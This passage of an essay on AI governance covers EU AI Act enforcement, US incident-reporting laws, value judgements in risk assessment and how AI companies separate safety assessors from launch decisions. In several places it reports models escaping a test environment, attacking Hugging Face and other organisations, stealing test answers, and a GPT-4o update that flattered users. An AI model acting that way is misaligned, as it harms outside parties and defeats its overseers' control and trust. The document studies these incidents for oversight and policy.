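Mistakes in a process rule also usually do less damage than mistakes in a ban. Casper and colleagues admit that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but they would still use it to decide who must register a model. If the threshold catches a harmless model, a company does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban at the same threshold would take a useful product away from people.

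### The EU's powers and the evidence for each

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act that summer but did not change the Commission's powers to evaluate and restrict models.

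| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| Request for documents and information | A stated purpose, but no sign of danger |
| Evaluation of the model | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Demand for safeguards | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk |
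| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |

The European Commission's AI scientific panel has 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). At least a simple majority must support an alert (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the panel's rules), and the panel must explain its reasons and describe the relevant facts (European Commission, *Article 90*). An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to do anything, just as the early-warning rules in company policies don't require a fixed response.

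To evaluate a model, the European Commission can demand access to it and even to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. *Article 92* requires the Commission to consult a board of member states first and to give the company its reasons. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, since the evaluation is meant to find that out.

The European Commission's *Article 93* ties a demand for safeguards to an evaluation that has raised serious concern, but doesn't state that condition for a withdrawal or recall, even though these burden a company far more. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a demand for safeguards, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Providers also have procedural rights, set out in the recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), which normally include at least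 ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases.

Astra shows how slow these steps could be. OpenAI's notice of 7 August might have given the panel reason to suspect a risk, but the Commission could not have demanded safeguards based on the notice alone, because the Act requires an evaluation under its own procedure. If an EU evaluation had begun on the next working day and taken the Code of Practice's 20 business days, it would have finished the day after Astra's launch.

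A negotiated commitment could be quicker. If a company offers to reduce a risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The Commission could have made OpenAI's limits on Astra's security functions binding in this way, without any finding about how dangerous the model was, so the public would not have had to rely only on the company's habit of precaution.

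The Code of Practice deals with uncertainty through *safety margins*, which allow for weak tests, later improvements and failed safeguards. Suppose a company's limit is a score of 60 on some test, and it thinks weak elicitation could lower a model's score by ten points. It should then treat any model that scores above 50 as over the limit. Signatories should go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included.

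This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Anthropic's old rule-out standard did. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The Code's weakness is that each company chooses its own limit and margin. The AI Office can question that choice, but only if it understands the tests almost as well as the company does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

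The Commission calls informal talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler found it very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

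OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, including the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

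The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to say whether models had broken out of containment on other occasions, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The Commission could ask these questions without proving that any model was dangerous. The enforcement known so far consists of such demands for evidence and has not restricted any model.

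One obstacle is staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The Commission can bring in outside experts, but its own staff still have to choose the models to examine and interpret the results.

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market, a legal obstacle that may be harder to remove. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test environment and attacks real systems. Some lawyers think it puts internal testing beyond the AI Office's reach. Herbosch concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover similar incidents in future.

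A strict reading would leave a large gap, because companies' internal models are often more capable than the ones they sell and may run with fewer safeguards. The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment freely, which is little reason to keep an incident from a regulator once an experiment has damaged somebody else's computers. Lawmakers could settle the question by requiring companies to report any harm outside the test environment, without regulating the experiment itself.

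### Provisional measures in food law

European food law has a clearer procedure for restricting something before the evidence is complete. Article 7 of the EU's 2002 General Food Law allows authorities to adopt such restrictions, called *provisional measures*, and review them when more evidence arrives. The article sets legal conditions for applying the precautionary principle. Claude Opus 4 and Astra are useful cases for testing whether the same conditions would suit AI.

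Authorities must first assess the available information. A food inspector can do this by buying a product and sending it to a laboratory. But the developer of a closed AI model holds most of the information about it, so a regulator can realistically make that assessment only with the power to demand documents and access.

The assessment must then identify a possible harm to health, which is an easier standard to meet than "serious and substantiated concern". Opus 4 would probably have met it, because people who used the model wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. If courts followed the virginiamycin judgment, a general worry that models keep improving would not be enough. Unlike food, a model usually does harm through somebody who misuses it, so a regulator would also need some evidence about attackers and safeguards. An AI law would have to cover more than health, since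 a cyberattack can do enormous damage without injuring anyone.

Scientific uncertainty must remain after the assessment. Most of the AI cases in 2025 and 2026 would satisfy this easily.

The measure must also be necessary to achieve the high level of health protection that the EU has chosen. This is the hardest condition to apply to AI. Food regulators have safety limits for many substances, but no government has said how much extra risk of an epidemic or a major cyberattack it would accept from a new model. The Code of Practice leaves companies to set their own criteria. Without a public standard, a court would struggle to decide whether a restriction was necessary.

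Article 7 requires measures to be proportionate and to restrict trade no more than is needed, taking account of technical and economic feasibility. These limits would suit AI well. A regulator could not withdraw a hacking model from everyone if restricting access to vetted users would give the required protection. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a provisional measure would be feasible only before publication.

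Finally, authorities must review the measure within a reasonable time, which depends on the risk and on the information they still need. Such a rule would have improved Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4, which the company called provisional without setting a date for a decision. For AI, a reasonable time would usually mean weeks or months. The regulator should also name the test it is waiting for and who will run it, or it may have nothing new to consider at the review.

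A measure that names a single model could become ineffective before the study is finished, because the developer can release a slightly different model the following month. Food law rarely has this problem, but AI develops quickly, so the measure would have to cover later models with similar capabilities.

An automatic expiry date would be safer than a duty to review, which doesn't guarantee that a restriction will end. The regulator could still extend the restriction, but would have to give fresh reasons each time.

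With these changes, an AI version of Article 7 would fill a gap in the AI Act. The Commission could briefly restrict a model on the available evidence while an evaluation was under way. In return, companies would get a deadline, which Article 93 doesn't give them. The earlier calculations support this exchange, since withholding a model's weights during a good test could be worthwhile even when withholding them permanently was not.

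### California, New York and Illinois

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. Almost all of its requirements concern disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a transparency report when they release one, and the larger companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state cannot stop a release because of a worrying test result, though it can fine companies that break the rules.

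Some of the duties produce evidence about models that the public can't yet use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that reporting helps the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

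Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (Wilson Sonsini, 2025) summarises both rules. The ban on false statements helps outsiders who can't check a company's tests, because it gives the company a legal reason to describe them accurately.

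The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended law keeps the requirements that produce evidence without requiring a judgment about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

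Laws requiring companies to report AI incidents have spread quickly. In July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Yet the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four types involve actual injury, death or very large damage, which the attack didn't cause. The remaining type has several requirements, and an incident must meet all of them:

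- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions and stole the answers to a test, but it isn't clear whether they tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not whether the models would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last requirement would be the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far from catastrophic.

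The main criticism of the incident-reporting laws is that a company must understand an incident before it knows whether it has to report it. Establishing whether a model deceived anyone may take weeks of investigation, and one purpose of a report is to start that investigation. The laws require the kind of proof that would be needed to justify a restriction, even though reporting places very little burden on the company.

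Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or hacking skills, or that expose a security failure. They would keep most reports light and give companies more time to report incidents that aren't urgent. This is a better design, although "unexpected" would need a clearer definition, since AI models surprise their developers in harmless ways every day.

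The existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. To judge the Hugging Face attack, a regulator would also want to know how well OpenAI had isolated the models, what instructions they had received and how long the company took to notice. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to be able to investigate and ask follow-up questions, as the AI Office is now doing.

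A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for danger, because a company that has to report only the risks its own assessments reveal can reduce its exposure by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum standards for the assessments and would let companies combine or anonymise some reports so that careful testers don't suffer for what they find.

### Federal testing in the United States

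The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It can test downloadable models without permission, as it did with several from DeepSeek in 2025, but it needs the developer's help to test a closed model.

After a 2023 executive order from President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report on their advanced models and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government's review of Astra in September 2026 was voluntary.

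Voluntary testing can begin quickly, and a developer may share more with testers who can't punish it. But a developer that expects bad results can refuse or limit access, and developers that cooperate face more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty to provide access would remove that difference without giving anyone the power to block a release.

Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead when a model threatens national security, because states often lack the expertise and the authority. But some state laws restrict how agencies may share what companies tell them about using their own models internally. A state official could therefore receive an early warning about an unreleased model and be unable to pass it to the federal experts best placed to assess it.

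## Whether assessment can be free of the decision it serves

The EU's scientific panel can warn that an AI model may be dangerous, but the European Commission decides how to respond. Many people think that experts who assess evidence should keep moral and political values out of their conclusions. Philosophers call this principle the *value-free ideal* and have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can follow it.

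### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't. Other writers had already pointed out that values influence which problems scientists choose to study. Defenders of the ideal could reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner wanted to show that value judgements are part of the scientific method itself:

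1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

If all four are true, scientists make value judgements as part of their job. Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want to be much surer that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. Philosophers now call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

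An AI tester who reports that a model can't help a novice make a virus is accepting a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. The tests can't prove the hypothesis, so the tester must have decided that the evidence was good enough. Someone who thought a missed danger was much worse than a false alarm would want more tests before reporting the same conclusion.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He thinks scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it.

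His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the batch, either the vet or the doctor will get the wrong advice. Reporting the probability instead can help both.

The same is true of AI models. In the earlier examples, a company that put the probability of danger at 10% could offer its model through its own servers but should not publish the weights, because the cut-off for publishing was 5.6%. If its testers had declared the model either "safe" or "dangerous", that label would have been wrong for one of the two choices.

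Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other.

Jeffrey's answer works for private beliefs, since someone can bet at four to one without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But an assessor has to report a figure and decide when it is reliable enough to include. If another week's work might change 10% to 4%, it could reverse the decision about publishing the weights. Whether to do that work depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Reporting a probability therefore reduces the number of value judgements the assessor has to make but doesn't eliminate them. Jeffrey also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how to assign probabilities, and that this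 and other difficulties might be fatal to it.

### Value judgements earlier in the research

By the time scientists can report a probability, they have already made many choices that affect it. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that these choices carry inductive risk too. The people who use the results usually don't hear about the choices, so they can't weigh those risks themselves.

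Her main example is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and decided by majority vote.

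A pathologist who classes every doubtful slide as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which may lead to weak regulation and more illness. One who classes them all as cancerous may cause regulators to impose needless costs on industry. The choice affected regulation, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

One remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received dioxin, so that they judge both groups in the same way. Douglas supports this, but it couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. The pathologists could recognise the slides from those rats, and most of the doubtful cases were among them.

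Choosing a method raises the same problem. If scientists demand stronger statistical evidence before they call an effect real, they will cause fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. A bigger study can reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Douglas argues that scientists' values can affect how much evidence they demand, but that wanting something to be true is never evidence that it is. An AI tester may run extra checks before calling a model harmless because a mistake could be disastrous, but may not ignore a successful attack just because the company wants to launch. The distinction is sound, but outsiders will often find it hard to apply, because a tester who records a doubtful attack as a failed one might be guarding against false alarms or trying to please the boss.

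### Betz's defence of value-free advice

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives a political reason for keeping values out of scientific advice. In a democracy, the public's representatives should set collective goals, and they can't do so if a few experts have already built their own goals into the findings.

Betz accepts that scientists who make plain claims on uncertain evidence have to decide which errors they can tolerate. He thinks they can avoid that decision by hedging. They can give a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say only that something is possible. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", which nobody hesitates to rely on.

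His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, gives its authors. It distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, under which authors should be only as precise as their knowledge allows.

Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is another value judgement. Betz replies that if the claim is weak enough, the remaining doubt has no practical importance. He is right about many individual statements, such as "We tried 60 times and failed every time", which is about as certain as a factual claim can be.

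But advisers can't always choose how to express their findings. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that this is one reason they cannot avoid value judgements. Suppose an evaluator must rate a risk as low, medium or high, but thinks it is between low and medium. Either rating will be slightly wrong, and choosing between them means deciding which mistake is worse.

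### Testing the replies on one evaluation

An invented example shows how much these replies settle. A company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that "significantly" helps novices write working attacks on software. The company gives 40 novices the model and internet access, and another 40 internet access alone. Thirteen people in the first group write a working attack, compared with five in the second. Another six with the model and one without it write code that crashes the target but doesn't take control of it.

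| How the testers count a crash | Successes with the model | Successes without it | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 13 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 0.06 |
| As a success | 19 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 0.003 |

**Scoring partial success.** The difference between the groups is highly significant if a crash counts as a success, but not significant at the usual 5% level if it counts as a failure. Betz's approach works well here because the testers can report both results. Somebody still has to decide whether each attempt crashed the target or took control of it, and some attempts will be unclear. Hiding from the graders which group made each attempt may not fully work, since they might recognise code that an AI wrote.

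Calling the result "significant" can mean two things. Statistical significance depends on how often one is willing to raise a false alarm. At a 10% level, the first result would be significant too. The testers can leave this choice to others by reporting the P value, as Jeffrey would want. In the policy, "significantly" means that the help matters. Whether it matters that a novice's chance of success rises from 12.5% to 32.5% depends on how much harm the extra attackers could do and how much risk is acceptable. If the testers settle that question themselves, they have largely made the company's decision for it.

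Before the trial, the testers spent three weeks on elicitation, developing instructions and tools to help participants get the most from the model. The model's success rate on practice tasks was 20% after the first week, 35% after the second and 42% after the third. The testers then stopped because they expected little further improvement.

Both replies have more trouble here. Jeffrey would want a probability that allows for attackers who prepare longer, but three weekly figures are a poor basis for one. Betz would have the testers report what happened after three weeks of preparation, which is certain, but the company needs to know what attackers could do after six months. The testers had to stop, and careful wording cannot replace the evidence they would have found by continuing.

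Hedging has two other limits. Ten choices like the one about crashes, each with two reasonable options, would produce 1,024 possible sets of results. Nobody would read them all, so the testers would have to choose which to report. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to work through every uncertainty and treats value-free advice as an ideal to approach.

A hedged finding can also determine the decision. "We can't exclude the capability" triggers stronger safeguards if the rule requires them until the capability is ruled out, but not if the rule requires proof that the capability exists. This is acceptable if the company's leaders chose the rule knowing its effect, because the value judgement was then theirs. But testers still have a lot of influence if they can choose between reporting "we can't exclude it" and "we found no good evidence of it".

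### The Red Book

US agencies faced this problem with chemicals that might cause cancer. After bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin and asbestos, some critics wanted to take risk assessment away from the agencies that wrote the rules. Congress asked for a study of the idea, and the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, advised against it.

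The Red Book distinguishes *risk assessment*, which describes a danger to health, from *risk management*, which weighs that danger against economic, social and political concerns to choose a response. It recommends that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two without moving them into separate organisations. The National Research Council gave several reasons:

- The main problem was a lack of data, and moving the assessors would not produce any.
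- A separate body would be slower to give agencies the assessments they needed.
- Assessors and managers have to talk to each other.
- A review of four agencies found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced the influence of policy on the science.

The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because the council could easily have missed a benefit from separation. It found no clear benefit, but it acknowledged that the agencies were hard to compare because they differed in so many ways.

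The council recognised that assessment can involve policy as well as science, because assessors have to choose between plausible assumptions where data run out. For example, they may have to choose how to estimate the effect of a low dose from experiments with high ones. The council wanted agencies to agree on standard assumptions in advance, with room for exceptions, and to explain in writing which ones they had used and why. Outside scientists would review major assessments, normally before an agency announced what it planned to do. The agency could reject their advice but would have to show that it had considered it.

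### Science and Decisions

By 2009, some of the Environmental Protection Agency's assessments were taking more than ten years. The agency had been working on its assessment of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, since the 1980s. *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 National Academies report, kept the Red Book's distinction but recommended starting with the decision. Managers, assessors and affected groups would first work out what the agency could do about a danger. The assessors would then plan a study to help the agency choose among those options.

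This gives managers more contact with the assessors, which could let managers pressure them over the science. The National Academies insisted that managers' preferences must not inappropriately influence the assessment. The advantage is that managers make many of their value judgements at the start, before they know which answer would suit them. In the worked example, an AI company's leaders could tell the testers that they are choosing between general release and vetted access, and need to know whether the probability of danger is above 5.6%.

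*Science and Decisions* also warned about unwritten assumptions. Agencies often gave no weight to chemicals that scientists had barely studied, which in effect treated them as harmless. An AI company would make the same mistake if it left a capability out of its safety report because nobody had tested for it.

### The EU's separate food authority

The EU separates the organisations that assess food risks from those that decide what to allow. After mad cow disease and other food scandals in the 1990s, its 2002 General Food Law created the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses risks and publishes its opinions. The European Commission, the member states and sometimes the European Parliament make the decisions.

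This arrangement makes political choices easier to see, because anyone can compare the published opinion with the decision, but the opinion still contains value judgements. In 2021 the authority concluded that titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, could no longer be considered safe, because it could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. The EU banned the additive the following year. Canada's health department reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found no conclusive proof that the colouring was a health concern.

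The two bodies disagreed about some of the studies, but they also applied different standards. The European authority asked whether scientists could exclude the danger, while the other body asked whether they had established it. The European authority could not ban the additive, but by calling it unsafe it had already judged how much doubt was acceptable.

### Which judgements an assessor can hand over

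Assessors can hand over judgements that someone can describe before the work begins. They have to make the rest themselves, because nobody can foresee every strange result and a committee can't vote on every prompt. The table applies this distinction to the invented trial.

| Judgement | Who can make it | What the testers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| How much help counts as "significant" | The company's leaders or a regulator | The size of the effect and its uncertainty |
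| Whether a crash counts as a success | The leaders, with the testers' advice | The result under each rule |
| How much time to spend on elicitation | The leaders set the budget | The latest gains and the reason for stopping |
| What to try during that time | The testers | The methods they tried and those they left out |
| Whether an unclear attempt worked | The graders | The number of unclear cases and how they counted them |

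The leaders have to make their choices before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick whichever scoring rule allowed the launch.

Disclosure is most useful when it shows how a judgement affects the result. If three of the 13 working attacks were doubtful, the testers could report that the P value would rise from 0.06 to 0.25 without them. If the graders disagreed, they should publish the vote. The report on the 1990 rat slides described agreement by four of the seven pathologists as a "consensus", which hid the disagreement from anyone who read only the conclusion.

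Assessors should also state whether they leaned towards caution. Suppose testers think there is a 4% chance that a model is dangerous but report 8% to be safe. If the company restricts models when the reported chance is above 5.6%, it would restrict a model it ought to release. Had the testers reported 4% and explained their worry separately, the company's leaders could have judged how much weight to give that worry.

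In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) suggests that when policymakers want advice as well as an assessment, experts should state the relevant values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several sets of policies that serve different goals. An AI evaluator might describe one plan for a government that mainly wants to prevent epidemics and another for a government that mainly wants to help medical researchers. The evaluator would still choose which plans to include, but readers could see what each one assumed.

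Assessors can't disclose judgements they don't know they are making. For example, a tester who always counts a vague answer as a refusal may never realise that this is a choice. The best way to find such habits is to give the original records to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's scores. Readers of the rat study learned how much the results depended on the pathologists only because others re-examined the same slides.

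## Keeping assessors and deciders apart inside one company

Assessors have to make some value judgements, but a company can still stop the people who want to launch a model from shaping the findings about it. Keeping the two groups apart is difficult when both work for the same chief executive. How well the separation works depends on who can block a release, who can overrule the assessors, and who can edit or publish their findings.

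### How a finding travels at OpenAI

Staff at OpenAI test a new model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then ask for more tests of the safeguards, or it can recommend the release, stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

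The group can't block anything, because the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI also lets the CEO decide without the group, so members can't delay a launch by withholding their opinion. The CEO or designee appoints members for one-year terms, so a member who opposed several launches could lose the seat the following year. The CEO or designee also chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group.

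The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the CEO's decisions. But the framework doesn't require the committee or the board to see a decision before it takes effect, so the model may already be on sale when they review it.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI can redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property. If the CEO overruled the group, the company should have an internal record of the group's view, but OpenAI has not promised to publish the disagreement.

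To comply with newer laws, the company also writes a justification for accepting a model's risks. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, this includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop being valid, so the board can later check whether those conditions have occurred. But the justification records the company's reasons for accepting the risk, and the assessors might have presented the case differently.

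### How a finding travels at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, then approve the report and decide both whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with the models. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

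The officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer approves decisions about models. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives complaints about breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who had a large personal stake in the company's success.

After the two have approved a report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the internal feedback. Anthropic created the trust to choose some of the company's directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Sending the feedback is a good rule because an objection can reach the trust even if the report omits it. But the board and the trust usually hear about the decision after the CEO has made it.

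They must both approve the report beforehand only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create the same risks anyway. This gives them real power to block, and it covers the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use.

Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every new model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and other staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted version. Until July 2026, those staff were also entitled to the full report. Even 200 informed readers make it harder for executives to misdescribe the findings in public.

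Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Under its February 2025 framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepts the written argument that the model is safe enough. The company named three internal councils as examples of bodies that might review its plans, but did not say who could overrule them.

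| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend against a release | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, in the draft report or feedback |
| Block a release | CEO or designee | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Overrule that decision | The board | The board, through its general authority |
| Edit the public account | OpenAI | Anthropic, which must disclose each redaction in a Risk Report |
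| Publish a disagreement | Outside assessors, within agreed limits | Outside reviewers, within agreed limits |

### How the separation fails

Assessors and executives often own shares in the company they work for. Suppose an assessor has shares worth $2 million and a delayed launch would lower the price by 5%. The delay would cost the assessor $100,000, whereas a missed danger would mostly harm strangers. Few people would falsify a result for that much money, but it could affect how they score a doubtful attack or whether they ask for another week of testing, and nobody could tell from the report.

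A fixed launch date has a similar effect. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The following year METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

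A company's own rules can also lead to rushed testing. Anthropic used to require a full round of tests every three months, and found that this made teams test often at the expense of thoroughness. One round finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. Anthropic counted this as a breach and extended the interval to six months. The longer interval is sensible as long as no new model appears in between without adequate tests.

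Executives who control test time and model access can influence a finding without editing its text. In the earlier worked example, a test that detected the capability 80% of the time was worth $47 million, while one that detected it half the time was worth nothing on its own. A manager can lower the detection rate that much by cutting the testers' time or giving them a weaker version of the model.

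Selective reporting can do as much damage. Suppose a company runs the 80% test four times, with independent errors, and publishes a negative result if it gets at least one. Readers who think it ran the test once will put the probability of danger at 2.4% and support the release. But a dangerous model has a 59% chance of testing negative at least once in four attempts, so the published result should lower the probability only from 10% to 6.2%, still above the 5.6% cut-off for restricting the model.

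A company's choice of words can also mislead readers. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

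Some companies have also put pressure on dissenters. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

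Managers can also ignore a dissenter without threatening anyone. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released it anyway because the company's measurements looked good and users who tried the update liked it. The model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later admitted the release had been the wrong call. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the company's best evidence of a problem its measurements missed.

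### The incentive to exaggerate

A company can also gain from overstating danger. A frightening announcement advertises how powerful its product is, and may help persuade governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In 2025, Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of having this motive. Safety staff have an incentive to exaggerate because alarming findings bring them attention and bigger budgets. Non-profit evaluators also have this incentive because they raise money from donors who worry about AI.

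One way to judge an alarming claim is to ask what the company gave up because of it. OpenAI delayed Astra's launch and withheld its best hacking functions from most customers, which is hard to explain as publicity alone. A warning deserves more suspicion if the company changes nothing because of it. This test is imperfect, since even an expensive delay can bring useful attention.

Independent tests are a better protection. When Irregular tested Astra, it confirmed a large improvement but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so readers could see the capability's limits as well as its strength. Companies usually seek outside reassurance that a model is safe, but they should have their alarming findings checked just as carefully. Otherwise, the public and the government may restrict the wrong models.

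### What happened before Challenger and Columbia

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared cold weather would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working, and did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without the engineers' agreement. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

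Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. NASA's reviews normally required contractors to show that it was safe. The requirement had changed overnight from ruling out danger to proving it, without any formal decision.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' original objection. A written objection sent directly to those officials might have prevented the launch.

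The engineers' evidence could have been stronger too. They had only hours to prepare, and their charts left out most of the flights without seal damage. When the commission plotted every flight, it found damage after the four coldest launches but only three of the other twenty. Assessors need time to analyse their evidence as well as permission to object.

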